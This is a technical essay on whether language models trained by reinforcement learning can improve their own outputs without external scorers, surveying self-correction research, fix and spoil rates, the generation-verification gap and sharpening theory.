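# Can a Language Model Trained by Reinforcement Learning Improve Its Own Outputs Without an External Scorer or Filter?

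## The generation loop and the places where a scorer acts

A large language model is a program that takes text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. The continuation is partly random, so the same prompt can yield answers of varying quality. Suppose the prompt contains a bug report and the faulty code, and the model writes five patches, which are short sets of edits meant to fix the bug. A scorer then ranks the patches. It might run the project's unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, or it might be a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good a patch is. The best two patches go into a new prompt with the bug report, the model writes five more, and the scorer ranks again. After three or four rounds, the scorer picks one patch to submit.

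A generation loop is a procedure like this one, in which a model's outputs in one round become part of its input in the next. The earlier patches in the prompt are called conditioning examples. Between rounds, the scorer acts as an in-loop selector, which selects the patches that go back into the prompt. After the last round, it acts as a final selector, which selects what to submit. A training scorer (an answer key, unit tests or a reward model) may also have supplied the reward when developers trained the model, long before the bug report arrived. The same program can fill all three roles, which makes them easy to confuse, but removing it from one role doesn't remove it from the other two.

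*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a scorer in every position. The system writes proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one of its three model versions was trained with a reward for better proofs. In the contest, it wrote 384 proofs of a problem in the first round, and two of the model versions judged each proof sixteen times. If no proof won unanimous approval, up to sixteen of the highest-ranked went into new prompts, along with the judges' written criticisms. The final choice used a different prompt, a scale from 0 to 7 and 48 judgments per finalist, because guiding revision and ranking finished proofs serve different purposes. An in-loop scorer often provides advice as well as a ranking, so a loop without the scorer loses both.

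### Which scorer can go?

The question of whether training can teach a model to improve its outputs by itself is precise only when it specifies which scorer is removed. Can a model trained with a scorer improve whatever it wrote last, good or bad, without an in-loop selector? If so, can the final selector also be removed, so that any output of the last round will do? Can the training scorer be removed too?

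| Case | Training scorer | In-loop selector | Final selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | present | present | present |
| No selection between rounds | present | removed | present |
| No scorer after training | present | removed | removed |
| No outside scorer at any stage | removed | removed | removed |

A model shows self-evolution if it improves its own low-scoring outputs over several rounds with no selector in the loop. The term comes from the EvoScale method in *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Self-evolution is compatible with the second, third and fourth rows of the table, which differ greatly from one another.

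Terms such as "verifier-free" and "oracle-free" do not settle which row a system belongs to. In *SVR*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) ask whether a model can decide to keep or revise an answer using only signals that it generates itself. They call their method oracle-free, but they state that the label covers only what the model sees while revising. Correct answers still determine the reward during training, which puts the system in the third row. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a loop with no selector at either point. Random subsets of the candidates go into the next prompts, and the submitted answer is drawn at random from the last round. They ran the loop on both ready-made models and models that they trained for it. A ready-made model seems to belong in the fourth row, but its maker may well have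 trained it against answer keys, so whether it lacks a training scorer depends partly on whether one includes that earlier training. When researchers do train without an outside scorer, something else has to supply the reward. For mathematics, this is usually a majority vote among the model's own answers, according to *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026).

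"Self-improvement" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to better outputs from an unchanged model or to changes in the model's weights. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how probable each continuation is. A generation loop doesn't change them, so the patches may get better from round to round, but the model starts the next bug report with the same weights. Changes made in training carry over to every later prompt. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), treats refinement during use and weight updates as separate stages, and its definition of "self" allows for outside verifiers and reward models. The case of most interest here involves both stages. Developers change the weights in training, freeze them, and then see whether the frozen model's outputs improve over rounds.

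### Two ways to train the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target outputs. Developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a target y, say bug reports and the patches that human programmers wrote for them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective in one line:

minimise E[ −log π(y | x) ], with (x, y) drawn from the collection of examples.

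Here π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to output y given prompt x, and E is an average. The quantity falls as the targets become more probable, so minimizing it makes the model more likely to produce them, without using any of the model's own attempts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the model's own high-reward outputs more likely. The objective is:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompts and y drawn from the model itself.

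The training scorer provides the reward r(x, y). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, explains that it is enough to check the result of each attempt and push the model towards the attempts that ended well, so nobody has to show the model a good route to the answer.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model writes five patches for one bug; one passes the tests and earns 1, and the other four earn 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. Each patch's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives the passing patch +2 and each failing patch −0.5. The update then makes the passing patch more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. Hou (2026),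 in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, worked with a small model that, under one prompt, solved only 0.08% of grade-school arithmetic problems per attempt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, so almost the whole training run would be wasted. Hou put three worked examples in the prompt, which raised the rate to 18.3%, and trained from there.

For a generation loop, the important difference between SFT and RL is where the training outputs come from. In SFT they come from outside the current model, which *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats as the method's defining feature. In RL they are on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the current model. Developers can use SFT to teach revision by putting flawed patches in the prompt and a good patch as the target. But the model then practises only on the flaws in the data, and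 it gets no training signal from its own bad revisions. Under RL, if the model breaks a working patch, the broken version receives a low reward and becomes less probable.

The boundary is less clear in practice because some developers sample outputs from the model, discard the wrong ones and run SFT on the rest. The model then trains on its own outputs, but a scorer has chosen them, and the discarded outputs still have no direct effect on the model's weights.

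### Counting right answers

Suppose a model writes five patches for each of ten bugs. On two bugs all five patches are right, on five bugs exactly one is right, and on three bugs none is. Fifteen of the fifty patches are right, so pass@1, the chance that one sample is right, is 30%. At least one patch is right on seven of the ten bugs, so pass@5 is 70%. Best@5 is the share of bugs for which a selector picks a right patch from the five. Any choice is right on the first two bugs, so if the selector also finds the right patch on three of the five bugs that have exactly one, best@5 is 50%. Choosing at random would average 30%, and no selector could exceed 70%.

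For a single problem on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Researchers estimate it by drawing a larger number n of samples, counting the c that are right and computing

pass@N ≈ 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. This is the standard estimator, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also uses. With two right patches out of ten, pass@5 comes to about 78%. The calculation has to run problem by problem. Putting the overall 30% from the ten-bug example into the single-problem formula would give 83% instead of 70%, because the right patches bunch on the easy bugs. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that uneven difficulty always pushes the true figure below the pooled one.

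The gap between Best@N and pass@N depends on the selector's quality. Hou drew 32 answers to each of 512 arithmetic problems and had one grader pick among them. With an accurate grader, the picked answers were right 77% of the time, which is the pass@32 ceiling. When Hou reversed one in ten of the grader's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53%, and selection kept only 57% of its possible gain. The same faulty grader did much less damage as a training scorer: two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain that an accurate grader gave. Training averages over many verdicts, whereas selection depends entirely on the top candidate. This is some reason to use an unreliable scorer in training rather than in the generation loop, although the result comes from one small model and purely random errors. A grader that checked only the format of an answer was nearly useless for selection and kept just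 16% to 30% of the gain in training.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracks what revision does to individual answers, which the previous measures do not show. It counts four outcomes: wrong to right, right to wrong, right both times and wrong both times. In the last two, the answer itself may still change, as when a model replaces one wrong patch with another.

Take ten bugs again, now with one patch each, four of them right. The model revises all ten. Two wrong patches become right, one right patch becomes wrong, three stay right and four stay wrong. Accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. The net gain of one hides a recovery rate of two in six and a harm rate of one in four. Writing A for the starting accuracy, Zhang's formula is

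change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate.

At A = 0.4 this gives the gain of 10 points. With the same two rates, revision can hurt a stronger model. If the model starts at 80% accuracy, revision lowers its accuracy by about 13 points, because it has many more right answers that revision can spoil and far fewer wrong ones to fix.

A final selector can hide this harm. If it chooses among the patches from every round, a good selector will pick a correct patch even if the model broke it in a later round. If the system instead submits the last round's patch, each change from right to wrong lowers the score. Success with a final selector is therefore weaker evidence that the model can revise its patches without help.

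### Why remove a scorer, and what goes with it

Tests are replaced partly because they take so many resources to run. Testing a patch requires running the repaired project with all its dependencies, usually inside a container, a sealed environment that someone has to build for that project. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that many real projects fail to build reliably in containers, and that storing and distributing large numbers of container images is also a burden. It replaces the tests with a model that predicts their results, so scoring takes fewer resources, but the model is still a scorer.

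With a budget of ten patches per bug, Zeng and colleagues measured an average of 92.8 seconds per bug when unit tests chose the patch, 18.1 seconds when a reward model did, and 16.6 seconds when the model revised its own patches without any scoring. Working without a scorer therefore saves about four fifths of the time compared with unit tests, but only about a twelfth compared with a reward model. Speed is a strong argument only against the tests, though a reward model also has to be trained and kept running. Outside software, a check can take far more computing time. *Squeeze Evolve* (Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fusion research, where one study of the plasma in a tokamak reactor can take more than 120 million processor-hours.

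Many tasks have no reliable checker. Code has test suites, formal proofs have proof assistants and arithmetic problems have answer keys, but Bay and Yearick regard such cases as exceptions, and even a test suite can pass a wrong program. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that a response in open-ended work can succeed in some respects and fail in others, and no single test can determine whether it is good. The cases with a training scorer and no selector therefore deserve attention. Developers can gather practice problems whose answers they know, while the problems that users bring later come without answers. A model that learned to revise its work on the practice problems might be able to do the same on the users' problems.

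Removing the scorer removes a check on quality from outside the model. An in-loop selector keeps a bad patch out of the next prompt, where the model might copy its mistake. Without a selector, the model has to recognise the mistake by reading the patch, and Maheswaran and colleagues argue that such a loop can only amplify solutions the model can already recognise and reproduce.

The Olympiad system shows how much an external check matters. Its own judges and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards both put its total at about 32 points out of 42. The official graders gave it 30, still enough for a gold medal. The whole difference came from two problems, where both sets of models gave more credit than the graders, who awarded each proof one point. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the models shared, which more judgments from the same models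 would not have removed.

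## Theory: what a model can gain from rereading its own output

A model that rereads its own patch gets no news about the bug. Everything in the patch came from the bug report, the weights and some random choices. This objection to loops without a selector has a precise form. Let T be the right answer, x the prompt, W the weights and y the model's first attempt. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality,

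I(T; x, W, y) = I(T; x, W),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Adding y to x and W reduces the uncertainty about T by nothing. A unit test is different, because the person who wrote it knew what the code should do.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept the inequality but argue that the gain is computational. The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to draw conclusions from information. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, so by this measure someone who knows the number learns nothing from being told that 89 is one of them. But finding 89 takes many trial divisions, while checking it takes only one. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so a first attempt can help by giving it an answer to check. They call what the weights hold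 but the model can't easily produce "hidden knowledge".

Some of that knowledge may be judgement that the model learned from a scorer used in training. If developers reward a model on thousands of problems with answer keys, information from the keys ends up in the weights, and the model may use that information to judge answers to new problems that have no key.

Rereading its first attempt makes it possible for a model to improve its answer, but doesn't by itself make improvement likely. The model can be misled by errors in that attempt, or introduce errors when revising an answer that was already correct.

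### Two rates and a limit

Suppose that a model revises over and over at the two rates that Zhang measures for a single revision: f for fixing wrong answers and s for spoiling right ones. If accuracy is a before a round, then afterwards it is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f.

Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it fixes, as = (1 − a)f, which happens at

a* = f / (f + s).

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation gives a′ − a* = (1 − s − f)(a − a*). Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by the same factor, so after t rounds

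a_t = a* + (1 − s − f)^t (a_0 − a*).

The starting accuracy a_0 fades out, provided the factor lies between 0 and 1. Below a* revision helps, and above it revision hurts.

Real values of f and s can be calculated from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which reports two attempts at each of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The paper gives changes as shares of all problems, so f is the share fixed divided by the share wrong at first, and s is the share spoiled divided by the share right at first. Before RL, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on the first attempt, then fixed 4.6% of all problems and spoiled 15.8%, so f = 4.6/47.4 and s = 15.8/52.6. After RL, it got 60% right on the first attempt, then fixed 5.8% and spoiled 1.4%, so f = 5.8/40 and s = 1.4/60.

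| | f | s | First attempt | After one revision (measured) | After five (projected) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.7% | 30.0% | 52.6% | 41.4% | 26.7% | 24% |
| After RL | 14.5% | 2.3% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 75.7% | 86% |

The last two columns are extrapolations, because Kumar and colleagues trained for a single round of revision. They caution that later rounds may be less effective. The limit of 86% is also uncertain, because the trained model's s is based on only seven spoiled answers out of 300. If it had spoiled fourteen, the limit would be 76%.

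Most of the difference between the two limits comes from the spoiling rate, s. The limit would have risen from 24% to 33% if RL had changed only the fixing rate, f, and to 81% if it had changed only s. An in-loop selector also keeps s low. A perfect selector that stopped revision as soon as an answer was right would make s zero, and the limit would then be 100% for any f above zero. On these problems, RL taught the model to avoid much of the spoiling that a selector would prevent. But a low s isn't enough by itself, because a model that never changes its answers has s = 0 and f = 0, and its accuracy stays where it started.

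### How well the formula fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on selected pairings of eight models and eight datasets. They measured the two rates in one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The measured accuracy followed the predictions closely. In another experiment, they set a small Llama model's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by choosing its first answers, and it converged on the same final accuracy each time. When they stopped revising each answer once it was right, accuracy climbed towards 100%, as the equation predicts for s = 0.

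*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, estimating the rates on 80% of the questions and predicting accuracy on the other 20%. With the repeated prompt "Think again", the prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The limits were usually lower than the first-turn accuracy. With "Are you sure?", for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash started at 41.4% on a set of mathematics questions and had a limit of 25.8%.

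In Yang and colleagues' theory, no number of rounds can take accuracy past the limit, but they go too far in concluding that this almost rules out revision without external feedback. The limit applies to one set of weights, one prompt and one set of questions, and the MATH figures suggest that training can change it a lot. Their own results show that the prompt matters too, since "Are you sure?" pushed the limit below the starting accuracy for a model that other prompts had helped.

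The formula's weakest assumption is that f and s are the same for every problem. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right and never spoils a right answer. In each round it has a 75% chance of fixing each of eight wrong answers, but it can never fix the other 32. In the first round it fixes six of the 40 wrong answers on average, so f looks like 15%, and with s = 0 the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. But in the second round it fixes an average of 1.5 of the remaining 34, or about 4%, and accuracy can never exceed 68%. Yang and colleagues begin with separate rates for each question. The long-run accuracy is then the average of the questions' separate limits, which can be far from the limit calculated from the average rates. They justify using a single pair of rates by showing that the averages stayed nearly constant over several rounds for one model.

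That may not hold on hard problems. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5's kept rising and reached 68% by the third. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper's explanation is that a stronger model has already avoided the slips a second look would catch, and its remaining errors lie in how it set up the problem. If so, the RL-trained model's 14.5% fixing rate would probably fall as the easier errors ran out, and 86% would be too high.

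Hard multiple-choice questions can also make revision look better than it is. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, rose from about 10% to 12% over repeated turns, and they suggest that random switching may explain the rise. A model that guesses afresh among five options each turn has f = 20% and s = 80%, so its limit is 20%, and if its accuracy starts below that, guessing alone will raise it.

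*MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same equation to determine when further revision is worthwhile, and presents it as a deliberate simplification that tracks only whether each answer is right. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) leaves open whether rates from one set of tasks predict results on another, and whether the rates of successive steps can be chained. A projection like the one in the table can be trusted only if both are true.

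### When judging is easier than writing

The formula takes f and s as given. One possible source of good rates is that a model may judge answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap = J(answers weighted by the model's own verdicts) − J(all answers),

where J is average quality, here the share of right answers. Suppose a model writes ten patches, of which four are right. It approves five, and three of those are right. Filtering by its own verdicts raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points.

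The same numbers describe a loop. Let the model reread its latest patch, keep it if it approves, and otherwise write a new one that has the usual chance p of being right. If it rejects wrong patches at rate r_w and right ones at rate r_r, then f = r_w × p and s = r_r × (1 − p), and at the limit

a* / (1 − a*) = (r_w / r_r) × p / (1 − p).

In the example, p is 40%, and the model rejects four of six wrong patches and one of four right ones, so the limit is 64%. If it rejected right and wrong patches equally often, the limit would be p, and rereading would gain nothing. The calculation assumes that every bug is equally hard and that a rejected patch doesn't influence the next one. A loop could do better if the model learned from what was wrong with the old patch, or worse if it copied the mistake.

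Song and colleagues give three conditions for a model to improve by training on answers it has approved. Its answers must vary in quality, its judgments of them must carry some information about quality, and the training must reproduce the approved answers faithfully. If the training falls short by ε, the improvement is at least the difference in average quality between the approved answers and all the model's answers, minus ε. Filtering matters because repeated training on unfiltered outputs can make a model worse, a problem known as model collapse.

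They measured the gap in several families of models by having each model generate 128 answers to each question and then judge them. On mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every judging prompt. With some prompts, the relative gap (the gap as a share of the room left for improvement) grew steadily with the computing power used in the model's initial training.

The gap depended heavily on the type of task. On factual questions it was below one point for every size of the Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. This fits the reply to the information objection, since extra calculation can't supply a date that the weights don't hold. Sudoku should show a larger gap, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. On four-by-four puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, but the smaller Qwen-2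 models had almost no gap. Checking has to be easy for the model itself, so the existence of an efficient method isn't enough.

A positive gap also doesn't show that revision will work, because in these experiments a separate program collected the verdicts and discarded the rejected answers. A model might judge answers well when asked for a verdict and still rewrite a good answer when asked for a revision.

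The gap tends to close as the model trains on its own verdicts. Song and colleagues found that it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for large and small models alike. For large N, pass@N also fell, which they attribute to the model's failure to recognise rare correct answers. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the process with two equations:

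dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE.

U_s is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best, and t is the amount of training. E grows with the difference between U_s and U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that this growth is roughly linear and that α is larger than β, so the model's writing catches up with its judging. Both uncertainties then approach a limit exponentially. For example, suppose α = 3 and β = 1, U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.6, and improvement stops only when the gap is zero. U_s falls three times as fast as U_v, and the two meet at 0.4. If U_v had started lower, they would have met at a lower value.

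The exponential curves fitted ten rounds of training well, explaining over 90% of the variation, and one small model's accuracy on its MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. The good fit is weaker support than it looks, because many processes that level off resemble an exponential over ten points, and a fall in uncertainty is expected when training directly minimises U_v. Sun and colleagues call the equations phenomenological, meaning that they describe the curve without deriving it from how the network learns. Their comparison of models at different stages is more useful. A model that had already been through SFT and RL improved far more slowly than one with only basic training and SFT, so a model that has already been trained heavily may have little gap left to use.

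### Sharpening

In Huang and colleagues' account of hidden knowledge, the model's score for an answer is the probability it gives to the whole answer, so the model doesn't need to write a verdict. They call any training that shifts the model towards its own highest-scoring answers "sharpening".

A model can gain from rereading its own output because the answer it gives is often not the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose an answer starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A there are three equally likely continuations, and after B only one. Each answer that starts with A then has a probability of 20%, while the one that starts with B has 40%. A model that picks the most likely word at each step picks A and misses the most likely answer. For long answers, finding the most likely one can be intractable, but computing the probability of any given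 answer is easy. Huang and colleagues prove that picking the most likely word at each step does find the most likely answer once that answer has a probability above one half, so training only has to raise its probability above that level.

How hard this is depends on coverage, the probability that the model already gives to its best answer. They measure it by

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(best answer | prompt).

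If the best answer always has a probability of 1 in 50, C is 50. If the best answer to one prompt in a hundred has a probability of one in a million, those prompts alone add 10,000 to the average. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and looks up probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C, so sharpening a model towards answers it almost never writes can take a very large number of samples.

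In this theory, the SFT method draws many answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and trains on it. Its guarantee is close to the best possible for a fixed number of samples per prompt. The simplest version of RL does no better, and it needs an extra assumption, that the best answer is clearly more probable than the second most probable. RL gains an advantage when it explores, by sampling from the model as it changes and adding a bonus for unfamiliar answers. It can then avoid the coverage requirement, provided the set of possible models has enough structure that what is learned from one answer applies to others.

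All of this concerns how to reach the most probable answer, and it is a separate assumption that this answer is correct. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption by sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than picking the most probable word at each step. But sharpening also reinforces the model's confident mistakes.

### Copying searches or learning from reward

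Sharpening trains a model to give one good answer. To get a model that revises its answers, developers often train it on transcripts of whole searches that contain wrong attempts, changes of direction and finally the right answer. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares imitating such transcripts with learning from reward as the permitted length of an answer grows.

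In their setting, the copying method receives n successful transcripts from an expert. The reward method receives n scored transcripts from the starting model and no expert transcripts. A transcript can be up to H tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Each token scores 0 until the right answer appears and 1 from then on. With H = 1,000, a transcript that reaches the answer at token 300 scores about 700, and one that reaches it at token 900 scores about 100.

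The result requires the starting model to have two properties. The first is heterogeneity, which means that its transcripts for the same problem differ widely in how efficiently they reach the answer. The second is anti-concentration, which means that on every problem the model has a reasonable chance of beating its own average score by a certain margin. Any expert that stays close to the starting model inherits much of its heterogeneity.

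Under these conditions, the copying method falls short of the best nearby expert by at least on the order of H/√n in the worst case, while a simple reward method falls short by at most on the order of H/n. When n equals H, these bounds are √H and 1, ignoring constant factors. They are 100 and 1 when n and H are both 10,000, and 200 and 1 when both are 40,000.

SFT trains the model to imitate roundabout and direct transcripts equally, without any sign of which steps were useful. A method with rewards only needs some of the model's own attempts to be better than usual, which anti-concentration guarantees.

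Setlur and colleagues checked the theory on an artificial task in which a small model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. As the permitted answer length grew, SFT fell further behind the expert. RL stayed close to the expert until the answers became very long, when the learned reward model grew less accurate. On MATH, they trained Llama models by SFT on wrong attempts followed by a right one, and compared them with a method that drew many separate answers and used a trained verifier to pick one. The verifier method was about eight times as efficient in computing power and six times as efficient in training data.

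The MATH comparison has limited relevance here because the winning method used a final selector and did no revision, as RL at those lengths would have taken too much compute. Setlur and colleagues count a method as verifier-based if it uses rewards in training or a verifier afterwards, so their theorem supports using a scorer at some stage. Their artificial task is closer to the case of a model that trains with a scorer and then works alone, but in that task the model makes one attempt at a sequence and doesn't reread earlier answers.

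SFT also beat the verifier method in some of their tests, on MATH problems where the starting model's transcripts were much alike. This helps reconcile their theorem with the good results for SFT in the sharpening theory, where the filter leaves one target per prompt, so the model has little variety to imitate. SFT seems to be at a disadvantage when the targets are long, varied searches, such as records of repeated revision.

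These results give conditions for improvement and limits on it. If f and s stay fixed, accuracy can't settle above f/(f + s), and finding an answer that the model almost never gives takes many samples. EvoScale's proof of steady improvement also depends on assumptions. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model meets such conditions, and two versions of the same model can differ. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 models judge their own solutions to logic puzzles and then trained them on the verdicts. Accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% for the version with one billion weights and from 31.0% to 40.7% for the version with four billion. Qi and colleagues infer that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% before its verdicts help more than they mislead, but this figure is rough because the two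 models' starting accuracies were so far apart.

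## Tests of models that were never trained to revise

The easiest way to measure a model's fixing and spoiling rates is to show the trained model its own answer and ask for a better one. This test measures only how one set of weights responds to one prompt. It can't show whether a model could learn to revise, because the model being tested was never taught to. "Never trained to revise" is also a matter of degree, since developers now use RL to train many models to reason at length, and some of that training may carry over to revision.

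*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, write feedback on it, and then rewrite the answer using the feedback, with no outside scorer. Later prompts included all the earlier drafts and feedback. The loop stopped after at most four rounds, and the last draft was normally the final answer. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to name a specific fault and a specific remedy, such as replacing a slow loop with the formula n(n+1)/2. On tasks with several goals, such as inventing acronyms, a draft could improve in one respect and get worse in another, so the model also scored its drafts to help choose among them.

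Across seven tasks and three models, the average gain was close to 20 points. The largest gain was 49.2 points, in dialogue, where judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 74.6% of head-to-head comparisons and its first reply in 25.4%. On grade-school mathematics, the only task with a single right answer, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points.

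### Leaked answers and weak first prompts

Other early experiments reported large gains on reasoning tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the sharpening theory, found that these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop. Revision ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the spoiling rate was zero. They reran the experiments with and without the key, and called the version without it intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model gets no outside information about whether its answer was right.

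| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Up to two rounds, key stops the loop | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Guessing could produce most of GPT-3.5's gain on the common-sense questions. Each question has five options, and the answer key is used to identify wrong choices. A program that then picked at random from the other four options would fix a quarter of the 24.2% of answers that were wrong. Picking again from the remaining three would fix a third of the answers still wrong, bringing accuracy to 87.9% after two rounds.

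Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

The wording of that request greatly affected the results. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on mathematics after one round with a prompt to report any serious problems. When the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain, it fell only to 58.0%, but a second round lowered it to 41.5%. With the same prompt, GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, went from 91.5% to 91.0% and stayed there, a loss of one question in 200. This suggests that revision didn't help GPT-4-Turbo on mathematics but did little harm.

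A weak first prompt can also make revision appear to help. One Self-Refine task asks for text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly require all of them. The feedback step checked for missing concepts, and coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% in the first draft and fell to 75.1% after revision.

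Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, answered 83.0% of grade-school math problems correctly. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. A revision method can therefore beat a single attempt but still be less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found similar flaws in other studies. One experiment compared first answers, written without any instruction to be harmless, with revisions written under that instruction. In Self-Refine, some worked examples for the first attempt had wrong labels, while the revision prompts had the right ones. The survey found no reliable case, on general tasks, of a prompted model using its own feedback to improve its best first answer.

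Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks whose answers are easy to check piece by piece. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each one's birthplace separately. They also found that models revise well when the feedback is reliable, so they conclude that the feedback is the bottleneck. This is consistent with how the generation-verification gap varied between tasks.

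Their checklist also applies to sceptics' experiments, because a negative result is informative only if the revision prompt is strong. Huang and colleagues tried three short feedback prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, which is weak evidence for a general claim about what models cannot do. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) still cites both papers for the view that self-critique fails when the critic shares the writer's blind spots. That may be true of current models, but results from GPT-3.5 and other models of its time can't establish it.

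### Correcting one's own error or someone else's

A model that leaves an error in place may not know enough to fix it, or may not have started looking for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and also gives the answer as 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Knowledge can't explain a difference between the two results, because the question and the error are identical. Tsui defines the blind spot as

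blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Tsui found an average blind spot of about 65% in 14 open models without reasoning training, over three sets of problems that ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%.

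Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 11.7% of the errors in its own replies, and adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%. With reasoning on, the rate was 84.3%. The ability to correct these errors was already in the weights, but the default prompt hadn't brought it out.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use for SFT. In most ordinary collections, the typical example contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning transcripts, the typical example contains 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 reasoning transcripts cut a small Llama model's blind spot by 76%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the transcripts came from outside mathematics. Modest training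 can therefore reduce the blind spot, at least for errors that someone else has planted.

These models corrected errors best when the errors were in the prompt, which is where a generation loop usually puts the earlier answer. But planted errors are often easier to correct than the ones a model makes itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result is the better guide to how a loop would perform, and it is close to the 9.7% fixing rate of Gemini 1.5 Flash before its RL training.

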